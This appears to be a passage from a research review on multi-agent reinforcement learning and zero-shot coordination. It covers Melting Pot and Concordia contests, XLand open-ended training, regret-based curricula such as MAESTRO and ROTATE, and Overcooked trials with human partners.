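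Universalization sometimes reveals weaknesses that the other modes don't. In a game about keeping two chemical reactions running, OPRE agents averaged 237.9 points with their training group and at least 138.6 in every scenario with bots, but only 1.5 when copies of one agent filled all the places. The group evidently contained specialized agents that depended on one another.

Results from Melting Pot games don't always come from the held-out scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports gains from communication in four of the games, but its agents were trained and scored only in the original games, with one shared reward, so the results are no evidence of how the agents would perform with unfamiliar co-players.

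### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023, researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a public contest on the suite at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants trained agents for mixed-motive games, and the organisers tested how well the agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and analyses the leading entries.

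The contest used a different scale from the original benchmark's. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), which analyses the entries, the organisers normalised each focal return by the range of the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines. An agent that scores above 1 did better than the best baseline, and one that scores below 0 did worse than the worst. In a game where all the baselines did badly, an agent can therefore score 1 without cooperating well.

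A ranking of contest entries is also poor evidence about training partners, because entrants may differ in algorithm, reward and training time as well as in their choice of co-players. Isolating the effect of the partners would require training one algorithm with several pools of co-players and keeping everything else the same. Madhushani and colleagues came closer to this when they compared frozen pools, and they found little benefit from mixed motives.

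### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report a contest that carried the same protocol over to language models. It ran in late 2024. Concordia is a simulator in which agents read descriptions of their surroundings and write what they want to do, and a program called the Game Master decides what happens. There were five environments:

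- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
- In State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to keep to it.

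To avoid rewarding exploitation, Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that an agent does well only by finding arrangements that benefit everyone. Cheating usually lowers the cheater's own score. They also included some uncooperative co-players to check whether agents would notice that cooperating with them was pointless.

All the entries ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the scaffolding, the code that manages an agent's memory, does its calculations and decides what text the model sees. They could test their agents on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then tested the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios, which used the same five kinds of environment but had new times, places, co-players and numbers of players.

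The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest, though in one scenario the agents averaged close to 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Smith and colleagues labelled the scenarios in advance with the skills they thought each would need. They conclude that agents had moderate success at negotiation but struggled with persuasion and with enforcing norms, which they labelled as discouraging antisocial behaviour. In their statistical model, however, the negotiation label lowered the expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points, as did each of the labels for persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, coordination and following conventions.

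The labels are also hard to separate from the environments. Four of the five environments, all but Haggling, carry the persuasion label. If the individual scenarios have the same labels as their environments, the estimated effect of persuasion is just the difference between Haggling and the other four. Haggling may be easier for other reasons, for instance because a price is simpler to agree on than a strike.

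After the held-out scenarios, the organisers put the top five entries and the rational agent into a cross-play tournament. The table gives their Elo ratings, with ranks in brackets. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the order is comparable between the columns.

| Entry | Held-out scenarios | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
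| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

Megamind, the entry that had done best with the designers' co-players, came last when it played with the other finalists, below the baseline. Part of this reversal may be noise. The 24 points between first and fourth place on the held-out scenarios correspond to an expected score of only 53 per cent for first against fourth, and the eventual winner's rank on those scenarios varied from second to 13th under four other ways of combining the same results. But Megamind came first or second under all five methods, so its fall suggests that its scaffolding worked better with the designers' co-players than with other strong entries.

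None of this is evidence about varied training, because the entrants trained no weights, every agent used the same model, and the finalists in cross-play differed only in their code. The model was small even for 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what later models can do.

The contest does show that agents can overfit without any training of weights. Several participants told the organisers that their agents scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, even though both sets came from the same five environments. Teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score, and they made 878 attempts in all. Someone who adjusts a prompt after each result is fitting the agent to the test by hand.

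## Open-ended training on generated tasks and co-players

Both an agent and its designer can overfit any fixed set of tasks. In open-ended training, a program therefore keeps generating tasks and co-players and selects among them based on the agent's current performance. In most of the experiments described so far, by contrast, the partner pool was complete before the cooperator started to train, or the map generator drew from the same distribution throughout.

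*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which a process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to the learner and that the learner can still learn from. A process that kept generating new kitchens in which nobody can cook would not be open-ended, because an agent could learn nothing from them.

### XLand's worlds, games and co-players

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional space that DeepMind built for this kind of training. Up to three players move around in it and see it in first person. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define a task as a combination of three parts:

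- The world is the terrain, the starting positions of players and objects, and the gadget each player carries. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three.
- The game gives every player a goal.
- The co-players are the policies that control the other players.

Goals are combinations of simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". A player earns 1 point on every step when its goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Players see only their own goals, so an agent has to infer from the others' behaviour whether they are partners or rivals.

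Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than $10^{16}$ terrains on a nine-by-nine grid and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. Unlike the generated kitchens, which varied only in layout, these tasks also vary in the goal of the game.

Each new generation of agents starts training by imitating the previous one, and the policies of earlier generations become co-players. The program adjusts the tasks to each agent's performance. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes the task selection as hand-written rules that accept or reject proposed tasks. Population-based training, which trains several agents at once and copies the settings of the better ones, tunes those rules.

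For the main test, Stooke and colleagues kept 1,678 pairs of a world and a game out of training and combined each with seven co-players, which gives 11,746 tasks. One of the seven never moves and another moves at random, so in 3,356 of the tasks the co-player can neither help nor compete on purpose. The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek. In one called Make Follow, the agent earns points while another player stands on a red floor. That player follows the agent, so the agent has to lead it there.

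### How XLand measures cooperation

Stooke and colleagues give every game a cooperativeness between 0 and 1. They list the possible combinations of true and false conditions and calculate

$$\text{cooperativeness} = \frac{\text{combinations that reward every player}}{\text{combinations that reward at least one player}}$$

Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Of the four combinations of met and unmet goals, one rewards nobody, two reward a single player and one rewards both, so the cooperativeness is 1/3. If both players want the pyramid near the sphere, the cooperativeness is 1.

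The measure therefore captures how far the players' rewards coincide, not whether the players need each other. The players in the first game can ignore each other completely. In the second, one player could push the objects together while the other does nothing, just as one cook can make soup alone in an open kitchen.

The test set contains equal numbers of games at different levels of competitiveness (1 minus cooperativeness), but the main score combines them all. Each goal's score is the agent's return with the least favourable mixture of co-players and co-player goals, divided by the best result that any mixture of trained agents achieves on the same terms. The researchers sort these scores and report 51 points, from the worst goal to the median, so that high scores on a few games can't hide failure on many others.

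Scoring an agent by its result with the least favourable co-player makes sense for competition, where the agent has to withstand strong opponents. For cooperation, this score leaves out most of what matters, because a willing partner can't raise it.

The best-known result is that the final agent earned some reward in every held-out task that people can solve. One rewarded step out of 900 is enough, so the result is evidence of broad competence but only weak evidence of teamwork. Stooke and colleagues separately report that cooperation emerged during training. They also report that the agent generally tags any player holding an object it needs, whatever that player intends. This works against rivals, but it would also remove a partner who was bringing the object over.

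*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extends XLand with production rules, which turn objects into other objects when some condition holds. The rules may be hidden from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment. A task can run for several trials, and the world resets between them while the agent keeps its memory.

Repeated trials change what a test of cooperation measures. An agent that remembers its partner's choices can succeed by adapting quickly, even if the first meeting went badly, as in a ten-lever game with several rounds. The new task space includes division of labour, experimentation and tool use, so an average over all its tasks wouldn't show how well agents divide work.

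### Regret as a rule for choosing tasks

Later methods replace hand-written selection rules with a single quantity, regret. For an agent $\pi$ on map $\theta$ with co-player $\pi'$, it is

$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi') = \max_{\pi^*} V^{\theta}(\pi^*, \pi') - V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi')$$

where $V^{\theta}$ is the expected return on that map and $\pi^*$ ranges over all possible policies. Consider three kitchens. In the first, the best possible score is 200 and the agent gets 190, so its regret is 10. In the second, nobody can deliver a soup, and the regret is 0. In the third, the best possible score is 160 and the agent gets 20, so the regret is 140. Choosing the highest regret sends the agent to the third kitchen, where it has most to learn.

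Samvelyan argues for using regret because it makes agents robust. An agent trained to keep its largest regret small never falls far short of the best possible result, while an agent trained for a high average may do very well in most settings and fail completely in a few.

Nobody knows the best possible return in a complex game, so researchers estimate regret. One estimate replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved so far on the map. Another, positive value loss, averages how far the agent's results exceeded its own network's predictions. Samvelyan used the first in a game with rare rewards and positive value loss in a game with frequent ones.

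### Choosing the map and the co-player as a pair

*MAESTRO* (2023) introduced a curriculum method that applies regret to maps and co-players together. Samvelyan explains why with an invented table of the agent's regrets, in which a higher number means the agent has more to learn.

| Co-player | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
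| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that picks the map and the co-player separately compares the average regret for each. It picks map 3 and co-player C, where the agent's regret is 0.4. The agent has more to learn from co-player A on map 1, where its regret is 0.6, and from co-player B on map 2, where it is 0.5. The program picks neither pair because A and B are each hard on one map and fairly easy on the others. For example, an opponent who attacks head-on may be dangerous only in an open arena.

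MAESTRO keeps a separate list of high-regret maps for every co-player and repeats these steps:

1. Find the co-player whose list contains the highest regret, and select it with high probability. Every other co-player keeps a small chance.
2. Either replay a map from that co-player's list or generate a new map.
3. Play an episode. The agent learns only from replayed maps. On a new map, the program just estimates the regret.
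4. Update the co-player's list with the new estimate.
5. After many episodes, freeze a copy of the agent and add it to the co-players with an empty list.

The small chance in step 1 is $\lambda/N$ for $N$ co-players. When You and colleagues ran MAESTRO in Overcooked, they used eight co-players and $\lambda = 0.2$, which puts the top co-player in 82.5 per cent of episodes and each of the others in 2.5 per cent. The copies must be frozen because regret estimates against an opponent that is still learning soon go out of date.

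Samvelyan tested the method in two competitive games. In LaserTag, a version of the game that Lanctot and colleagues used, the first player to tag their opponent gains 1 point, the opponent loses 1, and the episode ends. In a car race, the first driver to reach each tile of the track earns twice as much as the second. The six rival methods selected maps and opponents independently. Each combined either random maps or replayed high-regret maps with one of three kinds of opponent: the agent's current self, earlier copies drawn with equal probability, or earlier copies drawn according to the agent's chance of beating them.

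Agents from all the methods then played one another on 13 LaserTag maps designed by people and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, none of which they had trained on. MAESTRO's agents had the highest average return in both games. In a comparison on four LaserTag maps and three tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on the test map or track itself.

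The method comes with a proof that if training reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy against opponents who know the map. LaserTag is zero-sum, but the car race isn't quite, because a driver who reaches a tile second still earns points. The proof doesn't cover shared-reward games, and Samvelyan leaves cooperative and mixed games to future work.

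### Why regret misleads when the reward is shared

Unlike a map, a co-player can act against the agent, and high regret may come from a co-player that makes the game worse for everybody. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, the cooperator chooses a row of a table, its teammate chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

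If the teammate plays X, the team gets 5 whatever the cooperator does, so the cooperator's regret is 0. If the teammate plays Y and the cooperator plays A with probability $p$, the best possible score is 1, the average score is $p$, and the regret is $1-p$. A program that generates teammates by maximising regret therefore produces one that plays Y, which gives the lowest score with every partner. Holding down the agent's score is good play for an opponent in a competitive game, but here it loses points for the whole team.

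Some regret can't be eliminated. Suppose that two agents each take one of two objects and succeed only if they take different ones. One teammate always takes the left object and another always takes the right. A cooperator that can't tell which teammate it has, and takes the left object with probability $p$, has a regret of $p$ with the first and $1-p$ with the second, so its larger regret is never below 0.5. A curriculum that follows the highest regret will keep returning to these teammates without teaching the cooperator anything.

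### Choosing by return

The method used by You and colleagues is MAESTRO with return in place of regret, so it replays the pairs of kitchen and partner that score lowest. They made the same change to a simpler method that replays maps and uses self-play, and it also scored higher with return than with regret in all five test kitchens.

When the trained agents played one another, those trained with the two regret-based methods did worse than an agent trained on random kitchens, with no selection.

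The difficulty of the maps on each list may explain why. You et al. sorted their training kitchens by how well a trained agent scored in them. As training went on, MAESTRO's list filled with easy kitchens, while the return-based list filled with very hard ones.

Selecting kitchens by regret shouldn't favor easy ones, but both regret-based methods estimated regret with positive value loss. In a kitchen where the agent never delivers a soup, its network learns to predict zero reward and the agent receives none, so the estimate is close to zero even if a good pair could deliver eight soups. In an easy kitchen with many deliveries, the score has more room to exceed the prediction. The comparison is therefore evidence against this estimate in Overcooked and weaker evidence against regret itself. It did not include the highest-return estimate that Samvelyan used in LaserTag, where rewards are also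 rare.

You et al. acknowledge that low return can also lead to combinations that are too hard to learn from, and they plan to look for a measure of what an agent can learn.

### Generating competent teammates with regret

Wang and colleagues kept regret but also required that the teammate be able to play well. Their method, ROTATE, alternates between two phases. In the first, the cooperator is frozen while a new teammate learns to raise the cooperator's regret, alongside a partner that learns the best response to this teammate. In the second, the new teammate joins all the earlier ones, and the cooperator trains with teammates drawn from this collection. Each teammate is equally likely to be drawn, which avoids spending most of the training on conflicts that can't be resolved.

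The simplest way to require competence is to add to the regret $\lambda$ times the score that the teammate gets with its best partner. In the example above, playing X is then worth $5\lambda$ and playing Y is worth $1 - p + \lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.25 makes X the better choice. Wang and colleagues prove that a teammate that maximises this sum scores at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1} R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1} R_{\min}$$

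with its best partner, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest score any team can get and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest score that any teammate can produce with the current cooperator. If these are 200 and 0, then $\lambda = 1$ guarantees 100 points and $\lambda = 3$ guarantees 150.

A teammate can satisfy this guarantee and still sabotage. For example, a robot chef might cook well but stop for the rest of the game whenever someone comes too close. Its best partner keeps away and the two get a full score, while the cooperator comes close once and scores nothing more. The guarantee covers only games played from the beginning with the best partner, so the robot can raise the regret by stopping and still satisfy it.

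ROTATE therefore checks competence in the middle of games as well. The teammate maximises

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim U}[\text{regret}(s)] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim XP}[V^*(s)] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim SP}[V^*(s)]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the score the teammate could still reach from state $s$ with the best partner. The states marked $XP$ come from games with the cooperator, those marked $SP$ come from games with the teammate's best partner, and $U$ mixes the two equally. After the robot stops, no partner can score, so $V^*$ is zero and the robot loses by stopping.

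Wang and colleagues checked this in a five-step game that either player can end at any time with a penalty. Teammates trained on regret measured only from the start almost always ended the game in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did. Adding the simple competence bonus to regret from the start reduced this behaviour, but even with $\lambda = 5$, the teammates ended the game with an average probability of 0.21.

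The main experiments used the five standard kitchens and a foraging game, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates for each. Some were hand-written programs, and others came from self-play or from a method that rewards incompatible teams. Every method trained for the same total number of steps. The table gives the average score for the kitchens and the percentage of food collected for the foraging game. PAIRED, used earlier to design maps, here generates teammates using regret measured from the start of the game. "Lowest-return teammates" is a version of the loop that trains teammates to minimize the score.

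| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious co-play | PAIRED | Lowest-return teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

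ROTATE also beat the two other baselines, COLE and best-response diversity, in all six tasks. Its lead over CoMeDi was small in the foraging game, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Like ROTATE, CoMeDi's mixed-play trains partners to recover from the middle of a game, and Wang and colleagues credit this similarity for CoMeDi's strong results.

The exception is Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. Training with the worst possible teammates teaches an agent to rely on itself, which is enough in that kitchen but nearly useless in Forced Coordination.

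Average scores also hide weak pairings. In Cramped Room, ROTATE's cooperator reached only 34 per cent of the best achievable score with its least compatible test teammate, although no other method did better.

More cooperative teammates didn't always make better training partners. Raising the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ increased scores during training, but in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination the cooperator did best with unfamiliar teammates when the weights were moderate. A teammate that adjusts too readily gives the cooperator little reason to adjust.

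ROTATE's agents played in the same kitchens where they had trained, so the results cover new partners but not new kitchens. In a smaller experiment that extended the foraging game to two cooperators and two teammates, ROTATE scored 0.887 on the game's scale and CoMeDi scored 0.672. Each round of ROTATE trains a teammate and its best partner from scratch, which takes a lot of computation.

### Scale, selection and variety

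XLand's final agent had played about 700,000 different games. An agent that trains for longer in such a system meets more tasks and more generations of co-players, in an order adapted to its progress, so training length, variety and selection increase together. McKee and colleagues kept training length from varying with the number of maps by training every agent for the same number of steps.

Stooke and colleagues removed components of their training one at a time and found that each contributed. Selecting tasks by the agent's performance, rather than drawing them uniformly from the whole space, was especially important. A uniform draw offers at least as much variety, so the advantage must come from the selection. They also report that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. Great variety was therefore not enough in XLand,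 at least with the amount of training they ran.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the order in which ROTATE's cooperator met its teammates mattered by training a new agent with the finished collection of teammates available from the start. The new agent matched the original cooperator in three tasks, so the collection alone was enough there. It did worse in the other three, Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where the order of training also helped.

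They also removed the collection, so that the cooperator trained only with the newest teammate. Scores fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. The drop shows the value of keeping old partners, but there are two possible explanations for it. The cooperator had fewer kinds of partner to practise with at any time, and it could forget how to play with earlier ones.

Both experiments used three training runs per condition and only familiar kitchens. An experimenter could measure what variety adds in open-ended training by limiting the generator to a tenth of its tasks or co-players, keeping the selection rule and number of steps the same, and testing agents trained with the limited and full generators in cooperative games outside both ranges.

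## Trials with human partners

ROTATE's test teammates, like most of the unfamiliar partners in earlier experiments, were hand-written programs and trained agents. People are a stricter test because they may follow conventions that no self-play run produces, their skill varies widely, and they change how they play as they learn the game and their partner's habits. They also do things that few trained agents do. For example, when Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with people in Overcooked, the people rarely moved, a habit that agents trained by self-play had not encountered in a partner.

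### Why a copy of human play is a weaker test

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use the human proxies described earlier, which are networks trained to copy recorded human play. This training method is called behavioural cloning. Carroll and colleagues trained two such networks for Overcooked on separate recordings. They used one as a training partner for their agent and the other as a "proxy human" for testing, and they also ran a study with real people.

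Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen and divided them between their two networks. The proxy that Zhang and colleagues used for tests in Forced Coordination was trained on only three recorded games.

A single network also mixes the habits of many people. Suppose half of the recorded players circle a kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise. When a network without memory turns away from the onion pile, its input doesn't show which kind of player it is copying, so it sets off in either direction with equal probability every time. A real person would usually keep to one direction, and a partner could learn it.

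Unlike people, the proxy also does not learn during the test. In Liang and colleagues' trial, participants' scores rose as they played more rounds. About half described themselves as new to Overcooked.

The most serious problem is that an agent trained with a cloned partner can learn the quirks of such networks and then do well with another one made the same way. In Counter Circuit, the best agent from Liang and colleagues did no better with the proxy than an agent trained with a cloned partner, but with people, Liang and colleagues' agent scored 91.1 points and the other scored 53.5.

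### How the trials work

In most of the trials, researchers recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to play Overcooked in a web browser. Each person plays short rounds with every type of agent in random order, so that practice doesn't favour any one type. The researchers usually train several agents of each type from different seeds and pick one at random for each round.

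| Trial | People | Kitchens | Types of agent | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | All five standard kitchens | 5 | 300 steps (one minute) |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | 9 | One minute |
| Jha and colleagues | 80, with 40 per kitchen | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | 7 | 200 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73, divided between the kitchens | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | 6 | 200 steps |

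Multi-strategy Counter is the version of Counter Circuit that offers both onions and tomatoes.

Participants usually rate the agent after each round on five-point scales, such as how well it adapted to them and how frustrating it was. Strouse and colleagues instead asked people after every second round which of the last two partners they preferred. They also paid 10 cents for each soup, and the average bonus was $6.74 over 20 rounds, which corresponds to about 3.4 soups per round.

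Ratings matter because a person who makes up for a bad partner notices it even when the score doesn't show it.

### Partner pools

In the trial by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered more soups with the agent trained by fictitious co-play than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a cloned partner ($p < 0.001$ in each case). As in simulation, removing the early and middle checkpoints from the training pool reduced deliveries ($p < 0.001$), so practice with weaker partners also helped the agent cooperate with people.

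People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, but its advantage over the agent trained with a cloned partner was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes preferred another agent. Another mismatch between scores and preferences was that people preferred the agent trained with a cloned partner to the one from the jointly trained population ($p = 0.003$), although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered.

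Records of play may explain why the fictitious co-play agent did well. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent the most time moving in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which probably means it blocked its partner less often.

Liang and colleagues compared several kinds of training partner in their two kitchens. The table gives average scores with people. "Generated partners" means that the cooperator trained with partners produced by a generative model of the pool or recordings in that row.

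| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Counter Circuit, generated partners | Multi-strategy Counter | Multi-strategy Counter, generated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recordings of people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

Generated partners raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons, and six of those gains were significant. The gain for the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit was not significant ($p = 0.64$). In the eighth comparison, which used human data in Multi-strategy Counter, generated partners did slightly worse than a single cloned partner.

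The agent with the highest scores in both kitchens, 91.1 and 93.1, used both sources of data. Liang and colleagues first trained the generative model on the maximum-entropy pool and adjusted it with the human recordings. They then used the model to convert the recordings into lists of numbers, averaged the lists, and drew training partners from around that average. The cooperator therefore practised mostly with partners that resembled people, and its training did not depend only on the few recorded games.

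They put this agent's lead over the strongest competitors at 60 and 43 per cent. The leads calculated from their own scores are much smaller, at 20 per cent over the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit and 9 per cent over the cloned partner in Multi-strategy Counter, which is not significant ($p = 0.43$).

Fictitious co-play beat training with a cloned partner in the first trial, but in the second it scored less than half as much in both kitchens. Strouse and colleagues trained with a pool of 96 frozen policies for a billion steps, while Liang and colleagues used 24 policies and 100 million steps. Other parts of the training also differed, so neither trial shows whether simulated partners are better than recordings of people.

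Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, replaced the random choice of generated partners with the adversary described earlier. It picks partners that maximise

$$V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C)$$

where the first term is the partner's score with a copy of itself and the second is its score with the cooperator. A partner that can't cook scores nothing with its own copy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

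This method scored higher with people than five earlier methods, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and randomly generated partners. The last comparison is the most informative because both methods draw partners from the same kind of generative model and differ mainly in how they choose them.

In a smaller trial by Sarkar and colleagues, 25 participants played 20 games with four agents in two settings. To find out what good human teamwork looks like in the game, eight people also played in person with an expert human who had practised adapting to different styles. The four trials in the table above have no such comparison, so their scores show which agent did better but not how far the best one falls short of a good human partner.

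### Many maps, with and without varied partners

Jha and colleagues tested whether their many-map agents could work with people in kitchens the agents had never trained in. The rival agents had trained in those kitchens. The many-map agent scored higher than the fictitious co-play agent ($p < 0.001$) but lower than E3T, which had trained with a noisy copy of itself. Fine-tuning the many-map agent for 100 million steps in the test kitchen did not bring its score up to E3T's.

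People gave the many-map agent and its fine-tuned version the highest average ratings across seven questions and both kitchens. They rated the fine-tuned version significantly higher than both E3T and fictitious co-play ($p < 0.01$). The many-map agent collided with people least often, and people found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

The seven ratings were closely related (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the questions all measured the same thing), so leading on all seven is closer to one result than to seven independent ones.

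Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people can reduce reward. For example, a person might carry onions one at a time around Counter Circuit instead of passing them over the middle counter. An agent that fits in with this plan may deliver fewer soups than one that keeps to its own efficient routine and leaves the person to work around it. The person could easily find the second agent more annoying, even though the pair earns more with it.

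The ratings are consistent with this explanation, since people found E3T less adaptable, but the trial didn't test it. E3T had also trained for 3 billion steps in the test kitchen, 30 times as long as the fine-tuned agent, so it may lead because it knows the kitchen better. In that case it should stay ahead with skilled players too, whereas the many-map agent should match it with them if that agent loses reward only by going along with weak players.

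A third possible cause of E3T's lead is that it trained with a partner that often moved at random, which is good preparation for playing with a beginner. Comparing skilled and unskilled players wouldn't separate this from the difficulty of adapting, since both would make E3T's lead largest with beginners. Fewer collisions don't identify the cause either, because an agent that stands aside also avoids them.

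In the 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues, each participant was assigned to one of the two kitchens and played one round with each of six agents. One agent had trained on varied maps and varied partners together. The others were the many-map agent, three agents trained with different kinds of partner pool, and one trained with PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner.

The agent trained on varied maps and with varied co-players scored significantly higher than all the others. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. However, each average comes from only about 36 rounds per kitchen. Those rounds were split among eight trained copies of the agent, so only four or five people played with any one copy in a given kitchen.

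The researchers also checked whether the agent's internal state reflected how skilled its human partners were. They applied the classifier that identified early, middle and late partners from that state to rounds with people. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the match was loose.

The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in rounds with higher scores. This may be because skilled players are more predictable, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or because good predictions help the agent cooperate, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

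This trial did not include E3T, so it is unclear whether E3T is better than the agent trained with both kinds of variety. Each beat the many-map agent, but in separate trials. Comparing their leads over the many-map agent would give only a rough answer, because the trials used different participants and separately trained agents. Including both agents in one trial would allow a direct comparison.

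### Where simulation predicts the results with people

Tests with agent partners and tests with human partners often agree. In both, fictitious co-play beat self-play, and training on varied maps with varied partners beat training on varied maps alone. When Jha and colleagues moved agents trained in a single kitchen to an unfamiliar one, the agents failed with both agent and human partners, and people found them the most frustrating.

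Neither simulated test ranked the agents in the same order as the trial with people. The clearest disagreement concerns E3T, which scored lower than the many-map agent in simulated cross-play over the five standard kitchens but higher with people. When Jha and colleagues paired agents trained by different methods, the many-map agent was only about level with agents trained with partner pools, but with people it clearly beat fictitious co-play, which is a partner-pool method.

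Cross-play tests whether skilled players can cope with one another's conventions. Many of the people in these trials were beginners, so an agent's score with them also depends on how well it handles mistakes. Strouse and colleagues included untrained agents among their simulated test partners, and their simulated results carried over to people. Adding less skilled partners to cross-play might make it a better predictor of performance with people, though one trial is weak evidence.

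### What the trials leave out

All of these trials use Overcooked, where the person and the agent earn the same reward. Strouse and colleagues also paid people for each soup, which gave them a financial reason to cooperate. Neither player could gain by exploiting the other, so the results don't show whether an adaptable agent would take advantage of people in a social dilemma, as some trained agents did with cooperative bots. A trial that tested this would pay people for their own score and record both players' rewards.

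People also spent very little time with each partner. In the trials with 200-step rounds, Zhang and colleagues gave each person a single round with each type of agent. In the trial by Strouse and colleagues, people played 20 rounds but never met the same type of agent twice in the same kitchen. If a person played with one agent for an hour, the two could develop their own convention, and an inflexible but predictable agent might become easier to work with than one that keeps changing. People improved over a single session, so such a reversal is quite possible.

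The range of kitchens is narrow too. The many-map agents were tested with people only in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and they had trained on both floor plans. Neither trial included Forced Coordination, where a person can't make soup alone. The 2026 trial used the same game and two kitchens, so it doesn't address any of these gaps.
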